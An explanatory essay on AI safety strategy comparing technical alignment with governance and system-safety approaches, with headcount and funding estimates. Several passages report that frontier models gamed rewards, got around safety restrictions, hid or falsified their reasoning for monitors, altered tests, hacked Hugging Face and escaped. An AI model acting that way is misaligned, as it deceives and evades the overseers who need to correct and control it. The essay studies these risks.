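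The defenders also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Anthropic has since listed its shares on a stock exchange, though people without savings still can't buy them. Davidson's supporters replied that such barriers would keep AI systems out too, so only the few people allowed to invest would gain. This answers the charge that AI would end up in control, but it leaves most people just as powerless, and the problem becomes concentration of power instead of gradual disempowerment.

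Another critic, a reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argued that a technical solution, corrigibility, would prevent this kind of loss of control. Roughly, a corrigible AI helps people notice and correct its mistakes. Such systems would help, but their owners would also have to keep using them even if less cautious systems made more money.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms behind two accounts of this kind, including one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human power declines. If progress stalled, or governments interrupted it, people would have more time to respond.

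Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer or user wants, competition can still push the owners of aligned AI into decisions that harm everybody. If it means that an AI serves humanity's considered interests, alignment rules out gradual disempowerment by definition but becomes a much harder problem. Davidson's argument is strong against the idea that every human would lose power to obedient machines, but it does little to show that most people would keep any power.

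### The case that the final solution must be technical

People who favour concentrating on technical research can accept every step of this argument and still say that governance only provides more time to solve alignment, as Vanessa Kosoy did in her reply to Wei Dai. On this view, a halt achieves nothing if it ends before anyone has found a method. Some people apply the same argument to partial technical defences, and think that only a fully aligned superintelligence could keep humanity safe permanently.

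Delaying AI development gives researchers more time for technical work, and they may need that time to succeed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of AI development, researchers need enough time to make the next generation safe. If they run out of time, they fail, even if their methods would eventually have worked. Carlsmith thinks AI systems that do alignment research could help a great deal by shortening the time needed, but a company would still have to wait for their results. Time and research each make the other more valuable, so even though the last step is technical, adding another researcher does not necessarily help more than adding another year.

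The argument also assumes that governance can only cause delay. A law requiring every developer to use a proven method would make the developers decide together, without delaying the method's discovery or buying time for it. In the example of ten developers, this raises the chance that they all adopt the method from 35% towards 90%. Other laws could restrict the use of AI to seize power. A superintelligence that guaranteed permanent safety would also have to overrule governments that disagreed with it. Those governments would have strong reasons to resist, so Wei Dai's objection to a small group launching such a system on its own authority applies here too.

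A better argument for technical work is that cheap alignment would remove much of the need to coordinate. If an alignment method made the safest system also the fastest to build and the most profitable, developers would adopt it without a treaty. If ten developers decided independently, raising each one's probability of adopting the method from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the chance that all ten adopt it from 35% to 90%. Researchers might develop such a method sooner than diplomats could reconcile the United States and China.

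Customers could see the benefits of RLHF immediately, but they may not see the difference between a trustworthy system and one that only behaves well while people are watching, so a developer gains little by paying for the extra checks. Cheap alignment would be much easier for developers to adopt, but it would not stop somebody who wants the AI to cause harm, and it would leave misuse, war and seizures of power roughly as dangerous as before.

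The most ambitious argument is that aligned AI could help solve whatever problems remain. Davidson points out that human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on all three counts. He also thinks most work on a gradual loss of human influence should wait until the loss is under way, when people could study it with much better tools than they have today. But people have to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group in advance, because it may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

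He is right that this is a reason to work on sudden dangers first. But his argument depends on people being able to act on what they learn, and by then they may have lost some of the influence they need to do so. Good advice also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. If two countries each have a perfectly loyal AI, each AI may explain that both countries would be better off if neither raced, yet still advise its own country to race because it can't trust the other. AI could help by designing inspections that both sides trust, or by finding a bargain that people had missed. But leaders would still have to accept the inspections or the bargain, and they often ignore good advice.

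Together, these arguments show that solving alignment would make almost every other danger easier to deal with, but none of them shows that it would be enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe.

### The models that employees are afraid to release

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, now face these questions in practice. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest internal models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates.

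The companies' immediate problem is technical. The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. More capable models are also better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. According to the sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

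Policy experts cannot supply the missing method. But the companies have to decide what to do without it, and they cannot settle that this month by doing more alignment research. Employees have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing the models, but the companies' own staff would still use them. In August Anthropic said its employees relied heavily on an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding, agentic tasks and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The models that hacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

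Keeping the strongest AI inside a few companies would also concentrate power. Outsiders could not test these systems or compete with them, and laws that apply only to products on sale would not cover them. Trying to reduce the danger of misaligned AI could therefore increase the danger that a few people use aligned AI to dominate everyone else.

Mills' sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these fears are. But other evidence supports them. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic said in September that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). He also said researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Some of Mills' sources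 feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

A company that holds back alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Anthropic warned in a paper on self-improving AI that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for binding regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Either measure would also restrain a company's rivals, unlike its own promise.

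## What do safety engineers and social scientists object to in the technical framing?

Safety engineers would agree with Anthropic's spokesperson that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. They would say the same about training it well, because they do not think a model can be safe by itself. Whether it causes harm also depends on who uses it and for what purpose, who checks the results, and who has the power to stop its use. Some of these engineers, and social scientists who study technology, think AI researchers have been wrong to look for safety in the model itself.

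### Safety as a property of a whole system

System safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and organisations. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, told MIT News that American aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s while building intercontinental missiles. She has spent decades applying it to software and other complex technology.

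Accident investigators traditionally looked for the part that broke or the operator who made a mistake. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation on the newer approach, separates accidents caused by broken parts from "component interaction" accidents, in which every part may work as its designers intended but the combination is dangerous. Leveson, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), calls safety "a system property, not a component property". Accidents involving software usually start with a wrong or incomplete assumption about what the software has to deal with, so making it follow its instructions more reliably does not help.

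Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how analysts use her accident model, known as STAMP:

1. They decide which losses the system must avoid, such as deaths.
2. They identify hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough.
3. They draw the system as a hierarchy of control, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Managers and regulators belong in the diagram.
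4. They search the diagram for ways to reach a hazard.
5. They redesign the system to remove the hazard or, failing that, add a control that brings the system back to normal.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point above southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each plane carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and, if two planes get too close, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

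BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last two minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a warning but could not reach Zurich by phone. With 43 seconds left, the Zurich controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian copilot twice questioned the descent, but his crew obeyed the controller while the cargo crew obeyed TCAS. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

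The investigators found no technical defect in either plane and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. The faults lay in the arrangements around it:

| Part of the system | How it contributed |
|---|---|
| Controller | He was alone, working at two screens and busy with a third plane, and noticed the danger too late. |
| Air traffic company | Managers had tolerated a single controller at night for years. Maintenance work that night disabled telephone lines and a visual collision warning, and nobody had assessed the risk. |
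| Airlines | The Russian plane's manual gave priority to controllers, while the cargo airline trained its crews to put TCAS first. |
| Manufacturer | Its guide for pilots called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told them to follow it when the two disagreed. |
| International regulator | Its rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. |

The designers of TCAS had assumed that no crew would manoeuvre against its instructions, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. That assumption had already failed over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him although TCAS called for a climb, while the other plane's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The pilots avoided a collision at the last moment, but nine people on the 747 were seriously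 injured. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the international regulator a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

A more reliable TCAS would not have saved anyone at Überlingen. The German investigators recommended that pilots be required to obey TCAS even against a controller, and that at least two controllers be on duty in Zurich. They also recommended new equipment, including telephones that reroute calls automatically and an alarm that sounds until a controller acknowledges it. System safety is therefore not an argument for replacing engineers with managers. A written policy is not enough either. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had adopted a new safety policy eight months earlier and was still putting it into practice. It later accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of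 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### Applying the method to facial recognition

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) examines a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded it with public arrest photographs and searched them for the faces of members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched some of the politicians, and people of colour made up a disproportionate 40% of the false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the software reports a match, lower than Amazon recommended for such serious uses.

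An analyst following Leveson would start with a loss, such as police arresting an innocent person. The hazard is an officer acting on a false match. Amazon's recommended threshold controls that hazard only if police forces know about it and use it, and someone notices when they don't. The threshold has the same weakness as the TCAS guide, which airlines could read in opposite ways. Amazon could build the control into the software by refusing low thresholds to police customers. A city could require other evidence before an arrest, or ban its agencies from using facial recognition, as a few American cities had done.

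More accurate facial recognition would prevent some false arrests, but it would also help police track people they have no good reason to follow. Dobbe and his co-authors argue that measurement alone cannot settle whether such a system is safe. Amazon judged its system by what its customers had agreed to, while the ACLU judged it by whether it protected vulnerable members of the public. Dobbe and his co-authors want developers to give affected people formal ways to object during design, training and use. They acknowledge that some researchers worried about extinction, including Irving and Askell in their appeal for social scientists, had already recognised the limits of mathematics here.

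### Integrating safety measures instead of adding them

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by 96 experts, covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and, mainly, technical ways of reducing them. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, replied a week later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He objects first to the report's definitions. The report defines a "system" as AI models plus other software, such as filters and a user interface, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

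Dobbe thinks this confuses safety with reliability. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a facial recognition system that works perfectly could help a government persecute a minority. It is also not always necessary, since airlines can safely use fallible AI weather forecasts because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. He also objects to the phrase "unintended harm" for malfunctions that catch users by surprise. Once developers know that a malfunction can happen, they can foresee the harm, and he holds them responsible for preventing it.

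Dobbe wants people to integrate non-technical measures with technical ones, not merely add them on. He says developers take a finished model as given and then attach further training and filters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly had separate working groups for technical and non-technical measures. Dobbe would first define what counts as unsafe in a particular setting, then use that to set requirements for every part of the system, including the model, the interface, work instructions and staff training.

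Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that suggests medicines. The add-on approach is to filter out its worst answers and tell nurses to check the rest. Under the integrated approach, the hospital first decides which mistakes it must prevent, then works out what a nurse has the time and information to check. It uses both to decide how accurate the chatbot has to be, and doesn't use one if none is accurate enough.

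Kroll and colleagues warn that a person in the nurse's position often just ends up taking the blame. In 2018 the software in a self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, and the car killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although people who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration and make poor backups.

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety depends on the context of use and developers of a general-purpose model cannot know every context. He describes a "curse of flexibility" in which software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should do. He would prefer simpler, specialised systems in many safety-critical settings. But his own weather example counts against the strongest form of the oxymoron claim. If a fallible forecast can be part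 of a safe system, so can a general-purpose model, provided somebody designs the system around it. His argument works better against a developer who calls the model itself safe.

### How narrow is the field?

Other critics think AI safety already covers far more than extinction, and that people describe it too narrowly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the academic literature. They searched two large databases, up to 1 November 2023, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and with terms for stages in a system's life. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, which brought the total to 2,783. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one field, which left 383.

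They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or distorted images. The second largest covered poor monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, and the third covered badly specified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained papers on AI that resists correction or tampers with its own rewards, and a few that discussed extinction directly.

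Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and computers safe. They fear that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction puts off other researchers, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt that danger to resist safety measures in general. Their method favoured a broad result, because "robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning. They also acknowledge leaving out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where many people who worry about extinction publish.

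The review is good evidence that AI safety covers many kinds of harm, but weaker evidence that the field draws on many disciplines, since the largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms. It also excluded papers about a single application, which left out the studies of particular settings that Dobbe considers essential.

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that people in the field define AI safety more broadly than they practice it. Many would agree that it includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but they often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. This affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to follow its stated definition, with shared conferences and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

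Their best argument is that the same fault can cause very different harms. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what is in their training data. Kroll and colleagues discuss a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The boat in Coast Runners went in circles because of a similar mismatch between a measure and an aim.

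Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. This standard is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much effort should go to preventing extinction. They suspect that such work deserves no more priority than other kinds, but they don't argue the case in detail.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety with research on fair algorithms and on robots that work with people. It argues that AI safety researchers examined society only where humanity's survival was at stake, while fairness researchers were more willing to discuss whether anyone should use a technology at all, for example when police want facial recognition. The paper therefore proposes that graduate students in AI work on public problems as part of their training.

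### Who has authority over questions of harm?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues object that companies, researchers and journalists ask elite developers to judge the social effects of their own inventions. They say their argument is "about jurisdiction". Knowing how to build a system does not make someone an expert on what it does to people, and the developers are unrepresentative of those it affects. The title comes from Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which brought the design of cars into the argument about crashes after carmakers had blamed drivers and roads. AUC, the "area under the curve", measures how well a model separates one kind of case from another.

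Authority also matters inside a company. Kroll and colleagues question the use of a bias test or security audit if executives routinely release products that fail it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but could not stop the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Appointing an official critic is not enough either, because experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the role as a formality.

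Kroll and colleagues found a better model in the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with managers in advance on how much failure is acceptable. If a service exceeds that limit, the company delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so has consequences, such as having to hold a formal review. This works partly because companies lose money when their websites go down. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues want regulators to constrain the company. They also want the public to help define which losses count, as Nader did when he insisted on counting pedestrians.

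These critics chose well-known disasters and found ignored warnings, haste and bad incentives in them. Many organisations with the same habits never have a disaster, so the cases show how such habits can lead to harm but not how often they do.

### The disagreement about extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not want to diminish concern about extinction. They hope researchers from other backgrounds will bring fresh ideas to the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini keep catastrophic risk within the field but would not automatically give it priority.

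Kroll and colleagues think the focus on extinction is a mistake. They reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself, or about hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from the harm existing systems do. They also think the people who raise such questions ignore what safety science has learned, citing Ahmed and colleagues' study of the AI safety community.

Their position conflicts with their own lessons. They list failure to imagine what could go wrong as a cause of disasters. They recommend that teams assume a project has already failed and work out why, which is close to what people who worry about extinction do for civilisation. Some of the danger is also no longer hypothetical, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed. System safety would suit an inquiry into that escape, because investigators would need to know who had authority over the agents, what information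 reached those people and why the controls failed.

The difference matters for anyone choosing a career, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's argument is a reason to bring more disciplines into work on catastrophic risk, whereas Kroll and colleagues' argument is a reason to move people away from it.

### What technical researchers can reply

Technical researchers can measure some of their progress by testing a model before and after a change. Kroll and colleagues say technical solutions persist partly because they are easier to evaluate with numbers. They regard this as a bias, but numerical evaluation also makes mistakes easier to detect. They admit that little research has tested whether their field's favoured practices, such as documenting datasets, make AI systems safer. System safety has a strong record in aviation, but not yet in AI. METR found that models altered the tests, so technical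 scores are not fully trustworthy either.

A more serious reply is that lessons from past accidents may not carry over to AI that acts against its operators. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, say the traditional field has no equivalent of harm from autonomous AI. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, counts intentional losses as accidents, so her approach does not exclude sabotage. But it depends on accurate feedback, and unlike TCAS, which hid nothing from the pilots, some advanced models have reportedly misled the people monitoring them.

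Pilots can cope with a fallible weather forecast because its errors don't adapt to their precautions, but a misaligned AI might look for the weakest precaution and exploit it. Although a safe component doesn't guarantee a safe system, one sufficiently capable and hostile component could defeat every control around it. This is a strong reason to keep working on alignment, even if Leveson is entirely right about past accidents. Kroll and colleagues themselves leave open whether STAMP will work for AI, partly because developers train models on examples instead of specifying each step.

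Some technical researchers already use methods these critics recommend, including safety cases and METR's check of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar tool, the assurance case, in which an organisation makes limited claims about a system, attaches evidence, and can name the people who will challenge and judge those claims. One study they cite found a sociologist particularly valuable as a challenger, but somebody on the team also has to understand the model. Dobbe, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering, calls more for mixed teams than for fewer engineers.

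A safety case can still fail to change a decision, although OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company can sometimes put a warning ahead of a launch. Kroll and colleagues think it matters whether managers have agreed beforehand to treat such a warning as decisive, because otherwise they have to argue over each new warning under the same pressure to release.

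## Is non-technical work still neglected?

The mixed teams that Dobbe calls for would need more people from outside machine learning, and the policy work that MIRI and others took up after 2022 needs them too. How much each additional person adds depends partly on how many people already do this work. Career advisers call a problem neglected when it receives little effort relative to its importance. They expect the first few people working on it to achieve the most, because they can choose the best opportunities. In 2022, non-technical work on AI risk looked far more neglected than technical research, but by 2025 most of that gap appeared to have closed.

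### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field twice. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations and used staff pages, conversations with employees, publications and LinkedIn to estimate how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. He arrived at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time people count as one). His ranges were wide, at 99 to 558 for technical work and 41 to 203 for non-technical work.

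McAleese's September 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the totals at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. This time he found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. For non-technical organisations, he also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

Non-technical work therefore appears to have grown fivefold while technical work doubled. Some of this growth is certainly real. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300. But McAleese also included more kinds of organisation the second time. The 45 non-technical organisations in his 2025 table have 489 FTEs, which come from three groups:

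- Twelve organisations that were also in the 2022 table grew from 76 FTEs to 166.
- Twenty that started this work in 2023 or later have 195.
- Thirteen that already existed in 2022, but did not appear in that year's non-technical table, have 128.

So more than a quarter of the 2025 total comes from organisations that McAleese could have included in 2022. Although his technical list also widened, the original 3-to-1 ratio probably exaggerated how neglected non-technical work was.

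Another estimate from that time is just as uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gave 80,000 Hours' figure of 400 people, three quarters of them technical. Hilton averaged three methods. A database of AI safety organisations suggested 196 technical people and 151 in governance and strategy, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. A method that included more academics gave 580 and 100, or 5.8 to 1. McAleese's figures, slightly adjusted, gave 3.3 to 1.

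### Who is missing, and who should not be there?

Readers of the 2025 count raised several objections, and McAleese accepted most of them. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the count covered only people at AI safety organisations and so missed academics who do similar work elsewhere. The researcher put the centre's technical staff at 18 FTEs, whereas McAleese had counted 10. The count also omitted Chinese groups and policy organisations such as Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations.

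The count included too many people at other organisations. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, pointed out that its 25 FTEs work on a wide range of ethics, governance and humanities topics. Perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to governing very powerful AI, and the researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese had counted only 4 FTEs at the centre in 2022, so much of its apparent growth may come from a looser definition. The researcher also asked why the count included some developers but not others. The non-technical table lists ten FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind, but none for Anthropic.

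A stricter definition would include only work on the risks of very powerful AI. The table below applies the Cambridge researcher's estimate of a quarter to more and more of the broad organisations, and compares the result with 600 technical FTEs:

| Organisations reduced to a quarter | Non-technical FTEs | Technical FTEs per non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 489 | 1.2 |
| The Cambridge centre | 470 | 1.3 |
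| Also the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute | 448 | 1.3 |
| Also Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Stanford's AI institute and the European AI Office | 392 | 1.5 |

The last row probably cuts too much, because McAleese had already tried to exclude irrelevant staff. Even so, at least three quarters of the 2025 total for non-technical work remains.

The gaps in the count of developers' staff matter more. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimated that about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. McAleese listed only 85 technical FTEs at the first three and none at xAI. If all 373 are technical, the technical total rises to about 890 and the technical to non-technical ratio rises to 1.8, or 2.3 with the strictest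 non-technical count. But Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety", so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

All these ratios leave out most of the people who keep organisations running. McAleese sorted organisations, not jobs, so a manager at a technical research institute counts as technical. Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people held complementary roles, by comparing the number of researchers at each organisation with its total staff. That estimate is extremely rough, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357 people. If those 800 count as non-technical, then together with the roughly 100 people in governance they outnumbered technical researchers by about 3 to 1 in early 2023. The evidence that non-technical work is neglected is therefore stronger for policy and advocacy than for operations.

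Olson's figure is from March 2026, but it covers only four companies. McAleese's growth rates allow a rough estimate for the whole field. If technical staff kept growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by 30%, there would have been about 730 technical and 650 non-technical staff by September 2026, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

### What the numbers imply for one more person

The usual calculation assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of value. Suppose there are *T* technical and *N* non-technical people, and the weights *a* and *b* express how much each kind of work matters. The total value is then

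*a* ln *T* + *b* ln *N*.

One more technical person adds about *a*/*T*, and one more non-technical person adds about *b*/*N*, so the non-technical person is worth (*b*/*a*) × (*T*/*N*) times as much. The ratio is the same if the two kinds of work multiply each other's value, making the total proportional to *T*^*a* × *N*^*b*. This multiplicative model may be more realistic, since safety requires both an alignment method and developers who use it.

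If both kinds of work matter equally, the advantage of non-technical work is simply *T*/*N*, which fell from 3 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption | Advantage in 2022 | Advantage in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work matter equally | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Technical work matters twice as much | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Non-technical work matters twice as much | 6.0 | 2.4 |
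| Both matter equally, but each non-technical recruit takes up a third of an experienced colleague's time | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The weights cover tractability as well as importance, so if non-technical work is twice as important but each person makes only half as much progress, the two effects cancel out. The last row covers organisations' capacity to absorb new staff. It assumes that technical recruits need no supervision, which favours them, but it shows that a small difference in how much training recruits need could reverse the 2025 result.

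In 2022, someone had to think technical work was more than three times as valuable as non-technical work to prefer it on these grounds. By 2025, they only had to think it was slightly more than 1.2 times as valuable. Headcounts alone used to make a fairly strong case for non-technical work, but the choice now depends mostly on how important and tractable each kind of work is and which suits the person better.

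Both kinds of work compared in the calculation may still be neglected, because the field as a whole may need many more people. When a reader asked how many it should have, McAleese suggested that a few thousand FTEs might be the minimum, judging by similar technical projects in the past.

Returns to persuasion may also not be logarithmic. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argues that people seldom change their minds after one meeting. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He thinks officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. If he is right, a lone advocate may achieve almost nothing, and the fifth may achieve more than the first. Thin staffing would then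 be a good reason for a funder to hire several advocates at once, but a weaker reason for one person to start alone.

### Where the money goes

Funding for AI safety is growing faster than McAleese's headcounts. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, which gave roughly $570 million in 2025. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The bulletin does not split these totals between technical and non-technical work.

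More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. This category combines laboratory research with recruitment and training, so the totals do not show how much goes to technical research. The largest grants described in the announcement favour research, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts about AI, received $68 million over three years.

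Smaller funders have different priorities. Manifund expects the Astralis Foundation to give around $100 million in 2026, with an emphasis on international cooperation and on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia. Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academic research, is to give about $20 million.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares funding with scientific attention and finds that governance received money before it produced many publications. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. These figures don't establish that governance is better funded, because grants leave out what companies pay their own researchers, and McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff under interpretability. Publication counts also miss the briefings and draft laws that governance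 staff produce.

Lack of money seems less of an obstacle than it was. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own growth. If so, an extra person with the right skills can do more than the headcounts suggest.

### Arguments that the neglect continues

Some arguments for more non-technical work do not depend on a 3-to-1 ratio. In 2022 a doctoral student who had moved from AI to law argued that lawyers must start early because law develops slowly. The student cited a series of English cases on slavery. In 1569 a court considered what made someone a slave, but a ruling that a slave could inherit wealth came 194 years later, and a ruling on who could be enslaved at all came 61 years after that.

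This is a good description of case law, but legislatures can act much faster. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, a doctrine that takes generations to develop will come too late. The argument works better for statutes and treaties, because lawyers can draft them now and have a text ready if a crisis makes politicians want one. Segerie makes a similar argument about relationships. He thinks officials will act on a warning only if somebody has already explained what it would mean and how to respond.

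The law student also complained that most grants and fellowships favoured technical projects. A reader replied that funders were already interested in AI governance, and the student accepted that a shortage of suitable people might be the main problem.

*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, an April 2025 post on LessWrong, asked why the forum discussed governance and outreach so little. It argued that they could give alignment research more time and would still be needed afterwards. These arguments concern importance, so they bear on the weight *b* in the calculation, and their strength doesn't depend on how many people do the work.

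In October 2025 a manager who had left technical research argued that too few aspiring researchers considered other jobs. Some research fellowships received thousands of applications for fewer than 30 places, while organisations struggled to find research managers and programme managers. The manager had nearly turned down a job running a university AI safety group, and later called taking it the best career decision of their life. One reader objected that these jobs might be just as competitive, because people without a technical background could also apply. Neither gave application figures for the other jobs, which only employers can supply.

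### How much effort goes the other way?

A field that has grown may still be neglected compared with its opponents. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, used US lobbying disclosures to count lobbyists working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. It found 3,570 in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 total was 26% of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings.

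Many of these lobbyists also work on tax, health and other subjects, so they don't each count as a full-time equivalent (FTE). If each spent a twentieth of the year on AI, they would add up to about 180 FTEs. In 2025, the head of an American advocacy group counted about 56 FTE advocates for AI governance in the US. On this assumption, the lobbyists would still outnumber the advocates by about 3 to 1 in FTEs.

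Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025. They earned $37.2 million of it in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Spending kept rising in 2026:

- Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology and AI companies, with their trade groups, spent $20 million on lobbying from January to March.
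- Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.
- POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another sharp rise that quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties.

AI companies and investors also gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

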